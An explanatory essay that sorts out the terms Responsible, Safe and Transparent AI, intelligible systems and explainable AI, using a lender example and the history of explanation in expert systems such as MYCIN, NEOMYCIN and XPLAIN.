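# Responsible, Safe and Transparent AI, and How They Relate to Intelligible and Explainable Systems

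## What the five terms mean

Responsible AI, Safe AI and Transparent AI are three aims that companies, governments and researchers set for AI systems. Responsible AI is a set of principles that an organisation should meet at the same time when it deploys AI, usually including explainability, fairness, accountability and privacy. Safe AI is AI whose developers have reduced the risk of serious harm to an acceptable level and shown that they did. Transparent AI is AI that provides information about how it reaches its decisions.

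An intelligible system is one that its users can understand and predict, whether or not it learned from data. Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for explaining the predictions of models too complex to read directly.

The aims differ, but people often treat them as one because a system that comes with clear explanations also sounds safe and responsibly run. The differences are easier to see in a particular system.

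### A lender with rules, then with a model

Take a small lender that has to decide on loan applications. At first its staff write two rules:

- IF the applicant has missed more than two payments in the past year, THEN refuse.
- IF the loan is larger than half the applicant's yearly income, THEN refuse.

Everyone else gets the loan. A program that decides this way, by applying IF-THEN rules that people wrote, is a rule-based system. An applicant who earns 30,000 a year, asks for 12,000 and has missed one payment gets the loan, because one missed payment is within the limit and 12,000 is only 40% of 30,000. Anyone with the application form can check the result.

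A few years later the lender has records of 50,000 past loans, showing which borrowers repaid. It uses them to train a learned model, whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Training keeps adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the repayment records about as closely as they can.

A learned model can still be readable. Suppose the training produces this formula, with refusal for any score above 3.5:

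risk score = 2 × missed payments + 5 × (loan ÷ yearly income) − 0.3 × years in current job

The same applicant, one year into a job, scores 2 + 2 − 0.3 = 3.7, and the lender refuses. Nobody at the lender chose the numbers 2, 5 and 0.3, but a person can read them, redo the sum and see that a loan of 10,000 would have brought the score under the limit. A learned model simple enough for a person to read directly is called an interpretable model. Small decision trees, which sort applicants through a short series of yes-or-no questions, are another common kind.

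The lender may choose a more complex model. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes a trade-off in which linear formulas and decision trees are easier to interpret but perform less well on data with very many variables. A random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, can perform much better but is harder to understand. A deep neural network has too many internal values for a person to understand. Researchers call such models black boxes.

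If the lender switches to a black box, it can still offer a post hoc explanation, which is an explanation that a separate method produces for a finished model. One popular method, LIME, works roughly like this. The method takes the refused application and makes many altered copies of it, with a bit more income here or one missed payment fewer there. It runs every copy through the black box and records the outputs. Then it fits a small linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. If *f* is the black box and *x* is the application, the result is a simple function *g* such that

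*f*(*z*) ≈ *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ for applications *z* close to *x*.

The weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the explanation. A large weight on missed payments means that missed payments mattered a lot for applications like this one. But the lender made its decision with *f*, and *g* is a second model, so someone has to check the explanation's fidelity, which is how well it matches what the system does.

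The weights in *g* are a local explanation, because they concern one decision or cases close to it. A global explanation describes how the model works overall. The scoring formula above is its own global explanation. For a black box, the lender could train a small decision tree to imitate the model's decisions across all applicants and show people the tree. The refused applicant probably wants a local explanation, while an auditor looking for a pattern across thousands of refusals needs something closer to a global one. One does not replace the other. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) warn in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* that global techniques can be rather inaccurate about individual cases.

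### The aims applied to the lender

Responsible AI requires the most from the lender. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the term for principles that an organisation must meet when it deploys AI in real applications. On that view, a good refusal letter would not be enough, because the lender would also have to consider issues such as fairness. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a bank checking fairness by comparing approval and error rates across demographic groups before launch. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, apply the term to whole countries rather than single products. They score each country and define Responsible AI in terms of respect for human rights, protection from harm, inclusion and the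 public good.

The term "safe AI" applies less clearly to the lender. Mohseni and colleagues connect it with safety-critical applications such as autonomous vehicles, where a failure can injure people, and a loan model does not pose that kind of physical risk. Stanford HAI defines safety more broadly, to include risks to people's emotional well-being, political systems and human rights. Under that definition, a model that wrongly refuses thousands of borrowers could well count as unsafe. The institute's own example, an industrial control system, is closer to the engineering sense of safety. Engineers test the system under simulated attacks and sensor failures, and it falls back to manual control when something looks too unusual.

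The lender's first system, with its two rules, is clearly intelligible. It might not be if it had two thousand rules full of exceptions, even if people had written every one. Intelligibility also depends on the audience. A loan officer can follow the scoring formula, but an applicant who has never seen one may struggle. For this reason, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainable AI in terms of its audience, as AI that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. This definition is broader than the one given at the start because it also covers a readable formula.

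### The terminology of Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan

Mohseni and colleagues surveyed work from machine learning, data visualisation and human-computer interaction, and found that researchers in these fields used the same words for different things. To organise the terms, they drew up a table with two main concepts, intelligible system and Transparent AI, and grouped the other terms under them.

| | Intelligible system | Transparent AI |
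|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A system that users can understand and predict, through transparency or explanations | An AI-based system that provides information about its decision-making |
| Practical approaches | None given | Interpretable AI (models simple enough to read); explainable AI (explanations for the predictions of complex models) |
| Desired properties | Understandability; predictability | Interpretability; explainability |
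| Desired outcomes | Trustworthiness; reliability; safety | Accountable AI; fair AI |

The lender can therefore achieve Transparent AI in two ways. It can use the scoring formula, which is interpretable AI, or keep the black box and add post hoc explanations, which is explainable AI.

Some of the entries mean less than their names suggest. Trustworthiness here is a positive attitude among users, which grows out of knowledge, experience and emotion, and users can have that attitude toward a system that does not deserve it. Safety means less accidental misuse by people who misunderstand what the system does. That would help a loan officer who takes a risk score for a final verdict, but not the passenger of a car whose perception software fails even though the driver understands the system. Mohseni and colleagues mention Safe AI as a separate concept in the text around the table but give it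 no row. Fair AI means that people can analyse a model and its data for fairness. A lender's model could meet that definition and still be found unfair.

Mohseni and colleagues also describe transparent AI systems as the AI-based members of the class of intelligible systems. But by their definitions, a system is transparent if it provides information and intelligible if its users can understand and predict it, and the first does not guarantee the second. If the lender published every internal value of its neural network, applicants would have a lot of information about the decision-making but could not predict anything from it. Transparent AI systems are intelligible only when they provide information that their users can use.

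### Two meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" causes the most trouble, because it can describe either a model or a whole system.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, without a second method to explain it. They distinguish three forms of transparency, which they take from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation, as with the lender's formula. It is decomposable if each part, such as the weight on missed payments, makes sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. A neural network with a post hoc explainer attached is not transparent in this sense, however good the explainer is.

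Mohseni and colleagues apply the word "transparent" to systems, and they separate a system's transparency from the interpretability of the model inside it. A transparent system can therefore contain a black-box model, provided that the system as a whole informs people about its decisions.

The lender can be transparent in one sense but not the other. If it runs a neural network and sends each refused applicant a sound explanation, only the system is transparent. If it uses the simple scoring formula but keeps the formula secret and refuses applicants without giving reasons, only the model is transparent. So a promise of "transparent lending" could commit the company to either kind of transparency, and an applicant couldn't tell which.

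Graziani and colleagues use a car to explain the two views of transparency. An engineer asked how transparent a car is would think of the pistons and how the parts combine into an engine. A legislator would think of what the driver knows about starting, stopping and steering. They say EU legislation takes the legislator's view and treats transparency as meaningful information about the underlying logic. They brought together experts from eight disciplines, including law and sociology, to agree on common definitions. Their shared definition of "transparency" nonetheless follows the engineer's view, requiring that people know the role of a system's internal components and can simulate its behaviour.

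The international standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system, and sorts that information by context, system, model and dataset. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven regulatory and standards documents, including the EU's AI Act. Almost all contained transparency requirements, but these were often vague and differed considerably on what information to give and to whom. The researchers found no widely accepted definition of transparency.

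*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven definitions of transparency, including disclosing how a company collects personal data and disclosing enough for others to reproduce a system's performance. Stanford HAI reports results from an index that scores AI companies on their openness about matters such as training data and computing resources. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Because the index measures what companies disclose, a low score is weak evidence of whether anyone can understand a particular decision.

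### A vocabulary that has not settled

The other terms are not used much more consistently. *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) collects definitions from earlier papers and shows the relations between the terms as overlapping circles. In its diagram, transparency is the broad concept, and intelligibility, interpretability and explainability are facets of it. Mohseni and colleagues nearly reverse this, treating intelligible systems as the broad class and placing Transparent AI inside it.

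The definitions of intelligibility that Clinciu and Hastie found also set different requirements. Bellotti and Edwards, writing in 2001 about devices that respond to their surroundings, wanted each device to show people what information it holds, where that information came from and how the device is acting on it. Weld and Bansal, in 2018, called a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict the effect of changing one of its inputs. The lender could meet the 2001 requirement with a well-designed screen, but to meet the 2018 one it would have to test whether applicants can predict what happens if they ask for a smaller loan.

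Researchers even disagree about what other researchers have said. Graziani and colleagues list Clinciu and Hastie among those who equate "interpretable" with "explainable", but Clinciu and Hastie concluded that interpreting a model and explaining its behaviour are fundamentally different. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI for examining tissue samples, treats transparency as a property of systems and their governance, and cites Lipton in support. But the passage from Lipton that Clinciu and Hastie quote is about models, their components and their training algorithms.

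Interviews suggest that the people who build these systems share the confusion. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language-processing models. Seven of them said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output regardless of its internal workings, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself. The practitioners were more consistent than the academics. Despite their disagreement, the interviewees shared some intuition about the terms, although 15 people is a small sample.

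Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent and says that this makes explanation methods harder to compare. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more harshly that loose definitions let some defenders of the field stay "strategically flexible" when critics challenge them. The paper is openly hostile, but the concern is reasonable. If "explainable" can mean either a readable formula or an approximation of an unreadable network, someone can defend the approximation by pointing to the virtues of the formula.

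Fixing the words would clear up part of the argument. Three questions would remain, and on these the main views part:

- What belongs to what? Some writers put explainability, fairness and privacy together under Responsible AI, and some put safety there as well. Mohseni and colleagues make fairness an outcome that Transparent AI supports.
- Does safety need transparency? The industrial control system can hand over to a human operator without anyone being able to explain how its model detected the anomaly. Whether engineers can show that such a system is safe without understanding the model is a harder matter.
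- Do the old goals carry over? Mohseni and colleagues hold that goals set for intelligible systems should ideally transfer to Transparent AI. The lender's two rules gave applicants a decision that they could check and predict, and it is not obvious that a neural network with an explainer attached can give them the same.

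## What rule-based systems were expected to explain

The lender's two rules hardly need explaining, because an applicant can read both in a few seconds. In the 1970s researchers began writing programs with hundreds of rules, too many for any user to keep in mind. They called these programs expert systems because the rules came from human experts and the advice was supposed to be about as good as an expert's. Much of what people now ask of explainable AI goes back to the effort to make these programs explain their advice.

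The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University started building in 1972 to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a later account of the project, defines an expert system partly by whether people can understand it, so a program that gave excellent advice but baffled its users would not qualify.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

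MYCIN's rules had the same IF-THEN form as the lender's, but many concluded only that there was some evidence for something, with a number indicating how strong that evidence was.

A program can use such rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts it has and applies whichever rules fit them. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal. Suppose the goal is to find out whether C is true, and the program has two rules:

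- IF B, THEN C.
- IF A, THEN B.

The program looks for a rule that concludes C and finds one that requires B. It then looks for a rule that concludes B and finds one that requires A. No rule concludes A, so the program asks the user whether A is true. If the user answers yes, the program can conclude B and then C.

Backward chaining makes explanation fairly easy, because every question belongs to a chain that leads to the goal. The program only has to record the chain and print the part just above the question. A record of the steps a system took to reach a conclusion is called a reasoning trace.

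*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called Mary. MYCIN's 42nd question was whether Mary lived in a crowded environment. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was working on, number 533. It listed three conditions already established: Mary had meningitis, the meningitis was bacterial, and the laboratory had seen no organisms on the stain of a pending culture. If Mary also lived in a crowded environment, the one condition still open, there was weak evidence (strength 0.2) that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* was among the causes.

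When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN went one step up the chain and printed the rule that had made it look for likely organisms. It needed a list of these organisms to choose a treatment. A user could keep typing WHY until the program reached its topmost goal.

HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion down to the steps that supported it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes another consultation, in which the user asked how MYCIN knew that a patient had not received steroids. MYCIN had inferred this from the user's statement that the patient was not a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. It used one rule to conclude that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and another to conclude from this that the patient was not on steroids. MYCIN could name the rule it had used and the question that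 had led to it.

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, these commands began as a debugging tool that Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing the rule in English would give a physician some idea of why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis, who joined later, turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

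MYCIN's explanations were translations of the rules it used, so they were almost automatically faithful to its reasoning. However, it could explain only the reasoning that was written as rules. The group first wrote the procedure for choosing drugs as ordinary LISP code, which the explanation routines could not access until Clancey worked on moving it into rules.

### What physicians asked for

The MYCIN group believed early on that explanation would decide whether anyone used such programs. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that both experts and people seeking advice would be more likely to accept a program that could explain itself, which was a plausible guess.

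Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer system that gives medical advice. The scale ran from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table shows ten of the demands.

| The system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
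| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Show common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

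The survey doesn't show whether the physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy, because no item covered whether they would accept a less accurate system in return for better explanations. The two items on accuracy were about whether a system should *never* be wrong, and the physicians, who know that human consultants make mistakes, said that this was unnecessary.

The sample is another reason to interpret the results cautiously. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford, so they were presumably more interested in the subject than most. The other 61 were physicians at or affiliated with Stanford's medical school, and were the 41% who returned a questionnaire sent to 149 people. However, groups that differed in their expectations about computers, such as academics and private practitioners, did not differ in their demands. Half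 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again after the tutorial. Their average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72, apparently because they had learned more about the technology, but the relative importance of the items stayed the same.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was very accurate. This goes beyond their questionnaire data, because the physicians were reporting what they thought they would want, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. Still, the questionnaire is reasonable evidence that explanation mattered to the intended users as well as to the researchers who liked working on it.

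They recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that were "understandable and persuasive". *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* also lists persuasion among the reasons for wanting explanations, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. But a persuasive explanation only helps when the advice is good, and this tension has never been fully resolved. A physician about to follow bad advice would be better served by an explanation that exposes the mistake.

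### What the trace left out

The limits of MYCIN's explanations became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. Contrary to his assumption, rules good enough to produce a diagnosis were not good enough to learn from.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule was correct, and MYCIN could report that it had applied it, but the program did not contain the reasons for it. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours a child's teeth, which people regard as undesirable.

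Those steps are the rule's justification, an account of why a step the system took was reasonable. A trace can be complete and accurate without containing any justification. The lender could have the same problem. Its program can show an applicant that three missed payments caused the refusal, but the rule contains no evidence that people with three missed payments are bad risks.

A user who knows the justification for a rule can also tell when to ignore it. As Clancey points out, a physician might have to give tetracycline to a young child, despite the risk of discoloured teeth, if the infection could be fatal. MYCIN could not compare these risks because neither was represented in the rule.

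He gives a second case from outside the program. *Coccidioides*, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley, can cause meningitis, and physicians normally suspect it in people who have been there. Then unusual winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay Area, where people became infected without travelling. A rule that links the infection to the Valley does not help with these patients, because it does not record why the Valley matters. A physician who knows that people catch the disease through contact with the organism can work out that the wind might have brought it to them.

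MYCIN's traces also left out strategy, the plan behind the order of the steps. In Mary's case, MYCIN established that the infection was meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial. A physician would see the sense in going from the general to the specific, but MYCIN contained no statement of that principle. The person who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it asked about alcoholism. The age condition was there to spare the user a silly question about a child, but on the screen it looked like any other medical evidence. Sometimes there was no plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because someone had typed that rule in earlier.

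Adding justifications to rules is difficult. The tetracycline rule rests on facts about bone, which rest on facts about chemistry, and there is no obvious place to stop. Clancey thought people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. For example, most readers accept that a drug is bad for children if it blackens their teeth, and do not ask for the chemistry. He also found that experts often could not say why their own rules were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively.

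A satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research had discredited this account, but it still helped students remember a useful rule. Anyone who judged explanations only by how well people learned from them would have rated this one highly.

Ten years later Clancey claimed less for justifications. In the 1970s the group had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey came to see them as design rationales that people write afterwards, which help others interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right. This seems to me to fit the tetracycline case, where the explanation about teeth shows why someone would write the rule but not whether eight is the right age.

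### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Researchers developed separate remedies for the missing strategy and the missing justifications.

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored its strategy separately from its medical rules. The strategy was written as "metarules" that controlled what the program did next. The version that Hasling and colleagues describe had 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. They carried out 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding. As the program ran, it filled in the general plan with the patient's details and recorded each task.

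A user who typed WHY could now learn about the plan. When NEOMYCIN asked whether Mary had been in hospital recently, it explained that it was looking into her medical history to round out the diagnosis, and that some general questions remained. Hasling and colleagues give another example of the answers they wanted. A program asks whether a patient is taking any medication because it needs information about penicillin, and because it asks general questions before specific ones when it can. MYCIN could have given only the first reason.

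The group learned that every level of a plan has to be explicit. Whenever they left a decision inside ordinary program code, the explanation had a gap, so they rewrote two of MYCIN's low-level functions as tasks and metarules. In trials, they found that users needed to know the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. NEOMYCIN still could not justify the metarules themselves, and the researchers left that for future work.

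*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) dealt with justification, using as its test case a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. The program lowered the dose for patients who were unusually sensitive to the drug, for example because they had too much calcium or too little potassium in their blood.

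The original program could translate its own code into English, but the results were poor. Its explanation of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function listed three steps: adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and a physician would have trouble finding the one medically important fact, that the program was about to reduce the dose. Its explanation of why it needed the calcium level stated only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was part of checking sensitivities, which was part of beginning therapy. The explanation left out what calcium does to the heart because the program had no information about it.

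Swartout saw that the programmer must have known the reasons for the program's instructions but left them out. A program needs the instruction to reduce the dose, but it runs just as well without the reason, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder does. His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program itself and recorded the reasons for its instructions.

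XPLAIN worked from two stores of knowledge. One held facts about causes. It recorded, for example, that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, that this can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis has the same effect. The other store held general principles of treatment. One of them said, roughly:

If a finding can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, the system checks for that finding and gives less of the drug when it is present.

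To write the program, XPLAIN started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating poisoning, it compared the principle with the facts about causes. Low potassium and high calcium both matched, so it wrote a check and a dose reduction for each. It kept breaking down goals until it reached basic operations such as addition. This produced a tree that connected every instruction to the goal, principle and facts behind it.

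When a physician later asked why the program requested a potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the instruction in the tree and translated its origins into English. Its answer was that it was anticipating digitalis poisoning. It described how low potassium and digitalis each affect the heart, and explained that it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the physician then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity with potassium. Swartout stresses that the improvement came from the stored reasons, as the routines that produced the English were not very different from the old ones.

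XPLAIN recreated only major portions of the earlier program, and it needed people to write down the relevant causes and principles beforehand. Its justifications were only as good as what those people wrote. If they had included a false belief about potassium, XPLAIN would have generated a bad instruction and a fluent justification for it. But a cardiologist could have spotted the false belief by reading that justification, whereas the old program's explanations, which described lists and reduction factors, would have hidden it.

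### The requirements of Moore and Paris

By 1991 researchers had enough experience to write down what a good explanation facility should do. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine requirements, based on studies of how people explain things and on their own work with a toolkit for building explainable expert systems:

1. **Fidelity:** explanations accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning.
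2. **Knowledge from multiple sources:** the system can draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of what it did.
3. **Naturalness:** explanations are coherent and follow the patterns of human conversation.
4. **Responsiveness:** users can ask follow-up questions or get another explanation if they did not understand.
5. **Flexibility:** the system has several ways to answer the same question.
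6. **Sensitivity:** explanations take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the situation and the conversation so far.
7. **Extensibility:** developers can easily add new types of question and new ways of answering.
8. **Portability:** the general methods work in different subject areas, and developers can adapt them.
9. **Adaptive capabilities:** the system improves its explanations through experience with users.

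The first requirement is fidelity. To meet it, Moore and Paris say, the explanation facility must produce its text directly from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems, without relying on sentences that a programmer wrote in advance.

A prewritten explanation can become false when the program's code changes. Suppose a lender's program prints "We refused your application because you missed more than two payments" whenever its first rule applies. A year later the lender changes the limit from two payments to one, but nobody updates the sentence. An applicant with two missed payments is now refused and given a false explanation. If the program had built the sentence from the rule, the explanation would have included the new limit.

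The rule guards against this kind of error but does not guarantee a good explanation. A system can draw on the right knowledge and still leave out the part that matters, because sensitivity involves fitting an explanation to the user, which means choosing what to omit.

Moore and Paris describe a program that advised people on improving their code. In one example, it recommended replacing one LISP command with another that does a similar job. The two commands differed in many ways, but the explanation mentioned only that the new one worked on a wider range of variables, because that was the difference that made the code easier to maintain. The program also defined a technical term because its record of the user indicated that the user did not know it. The user was better off without the full list of differences, but a user who cared about speed might have needed one that the program left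 out.

The list sets out nine design goals. Moore and Paris did not test whether a system that met them all would help users make better decisions. They admitted that much remained unsolved, including how a system should keep track of a long conversation.

### Systems that act without waiting for a question

During a MYCIN consultation, the user had many chances to type WHY to ask for an explanation. But around 2000, researchers were building "context-aware" systems, which sense their surroundings and act without instructions, for example by forwarding a person's calls to whichever room they are in. People may not realise that such a system has acted, so they have no reason to ask about it.

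Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, therefore made intelligibility a duty of the system, which must show users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They proposed four design principles:

1. Inform users of what the system can currently do and how it understands the situation.
2. Give feedback, both before an action (what will happen if I do this?) and during and after it (what am I doing, and what have I done?).
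3. Make people's identities and actions visible to one another, especially when they share restricted information.
4. Give users control over actions that affect them, whether the system or another person takes them.

The third principle concerns what Bellotti and Edwards call accountability, by which they mean that users should answer to each other for what they do through the system. Writers on Responsible AI more often use the word to mean that an organisation should answer for its system.

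Their simplest example is a home thermostat. It can measure the temperature but not whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is there and whether one of them has just come back from a run. So it lets people choose the setting. It also displays that setting, so if the setting is reasonable and the room is still sweltering, the owner can work out that the air conditioner is broken. If the thermostat were hidden and had no display, it might still work perfectly well, but the owner couldn't tell a fault from a bad setting.

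The thermostat has no WHY command, so it can't explain itself as MYCIN does. People can understand it because it shows one number where they can see and change it. *Are Explanations Always Important?*, based partly on interviews with 21 people about everyday intelligent systems, likewise found that understanding a system does not always depend on explanations, which suggests that some systems may need only a good display.

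Bellotti and Edwards also thought the right amount of control depends on how reliably the system can infer what the user wants. If there is only slight doubt, the system can act, as long as the user can easily correct it. If there is serious doubt, it should ask for confirmation. If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices. Their example of failure was automatic correction in Microsoft Word, which infuriated people because it was so hard to stop or undo, a problem that explaining the spelling rules would not have done much to solve.

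They also had a technical worry, which resembles the fidelity rule of Moore and Paris. Other researchers had proposed building context-aware applications from ready-made parts, with one part for sensing and reasoning and another for the user interface. This is convenient for programmers, but the interface may then have no information about how the system reached its conclusion. Suppose an application receives the message "these people are in a meeting" and shares their notes among them. It cannot show them whether the conclusion came from a calendar or from how close together they were standing, unless someone designs the other parts to pass that information on.

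### Testing Why and Why Not

Most of this work rested on experience and argument. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, instead ran two experiments to measure whether explanations helped people understand a system. The system made its decisions with a small decision tree learned from data rather than with handwritten rules. Participants saw examples of its behaviour, with different kinds of explanation or none, and then took a test of how well they understood it.

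A decision tree is well suited to giving the kind of answer that MYCIN gave. For example, the lender's model could be a tree that first checks whether the applicant has missed more than two payments, and then whether the loan is larger than half the applicant's income. The applicant from before, with one missed payment, an income of 30,000 and a request for 12,000, would get the loan.

- A Why explanation follows the path that the tree took: you got the loan because you missed no more than two payments and asked for no more than half your income.
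- A Why Not explanation deals with the outcome that did not happen: we did not refuse you, because that would have taken more than two missed payments or a loan of more than 15,000.

Participants who received Why explanations understood the system better than those who received Why Not explanations or no explanations. This is much better evidence than a survey of what people say they want, because participants had to show that they understood.

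The tree in these experiments was small, though, and a large one could produce explanations too long to use. If the lender's tree tested 20 conditions before reaching a decision, a Why explanation could include all 20. A complete Why Not explanation could be longer still, since it would have to cover every path to the other outcome, and a big tree might have hundreds. All the conditions would be accurate, but few applicants would read to the end. Explanations of a small system can easily be both faithful and useful, but as the system grows, someone has to choose between the two, or at least decide what to cut.

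### The goals this tradition set

Researchers are still arguing about whether these goals survive in learned models that are too complex to read. For the systems they were building at the time, the researchers wanted the following:

- **Answers about particular decisions.** Users can ask why the system did something, how it reached a conclusion and why it did not do something else.
- **Fidelity.** The explanation matches what the system does, preferably because both come from the same knowledge.
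- **Justification.** The system can give the reasons behind its rules, so that people can recognise a case in which a rule should not apply.
- **Explicit strategy.** Users can see the overall plan as well as the individual steps.
- **Fit to the user.** Explanations suit what the person already knows, stay short enough to use and allow follow-up questions.
- **Visible state.** A system that acts on its own shows what it has sensed, what it has concluded and what it is doing.
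- **Prediction.** People who have used the system can say what it will do in a new case.
- **Correction and control.** Experts can find and repair faulty knowledge, and users can stop or reverse an action that they did not want.

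## The view that Responsible AI contains explainability, fairness and privacy

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues survey about 400 papers on explaining learned models, then argue that Responsible AI requires fairness, accountability and privacy as well as explainability. They connect explanation to how an organisation behaves, whereas MYCIN's builders wanted explanations to improve their program.

The lender could give every refused applicant an accurate explanation and still refuse women more often than equally reliable men, put nobody in charge of complaints, and keep bank statements on an unprotected server.

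The short form of the view names only explainability, fairness and privacy, leaving out accountability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues shorten it in a similar way in one sentence of their conclusion, although they mention accountability a few lines later. The omission matters because accountability, in the European Commission's account that they follow, covers audits, reports of harm, documented trade-offs and redress for people whom a system has treated unjustly. If a model wrongly refuses a loan applicant, for example, someone at the lender has to compensate the applicant because the model cannot.

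### Nine goals of explanation

Different audiences want explanations for different reasons. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort these reasons into nine goals and list the papers that address each one. The last column below shows the number of papers for each goal, and one paper can count towards several goals.

| Goal | What an explanation should help people do | Main audience | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
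| Informativeness | Learn how the model relates its inputs to its outputs | Everyone | about 110 |
| Transferability | See the model's limits and reuse it on other problems | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Take part in improving the model without being an expert | Product owners, managers, affected users | 31 |
| Confidence | Judge how stable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
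| Fairness | Check what influenced a result and look for bias | Affected users, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Be confident that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected users | 9 |
| Interactivity | Adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, affected users | 8 |
| Causality | Find possible causes to test further | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Find out what private information the model has captured | Affected users, regulators | 1 |

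Several of these goals can apply to a single loan refusal. The lender's data scientist may want to know whether a model trained on city borrowers will work for a rural branch, which is a question of transferability. A regulator is more likely to care about fairness.

An explanation can also meet one goal, such as informing people, but fail another, such as identifying causes. Suppose a model has learned that people with old phones repay loans less often. An applicant could learn from an accurate explanation that their phone counted against them. But the model has only found a correlation, and buying a new phone would not make anyone a better borrower. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues therefore expect explanations to suggest causes for further testing, not to prove them.

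Fairness and privacy, which are also principles of Responsible AI, account for only 15 of roughly 245 entries. The survey describes privacy awareness as "almost forgotten". The counts reflect researchers' stated goals up to 2019, not how well explanations achieved them. They suggest that Responsible AI was then more a proposal for the field than a description of it.

Organisations that publish AI principles were paying more attention to fairness. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a review of 32 sets of principles, in which 28 covered explainability and 26 of those also covered fairness. They conclude that organisations usually consider the two together. That seems right, but the counts are weak evidence that one depends on the other. Fairness may appear in nearly every such document, and only four in the review left out explainability, which is too few for a useful comparison.

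### AI-specific and end-to-end principles

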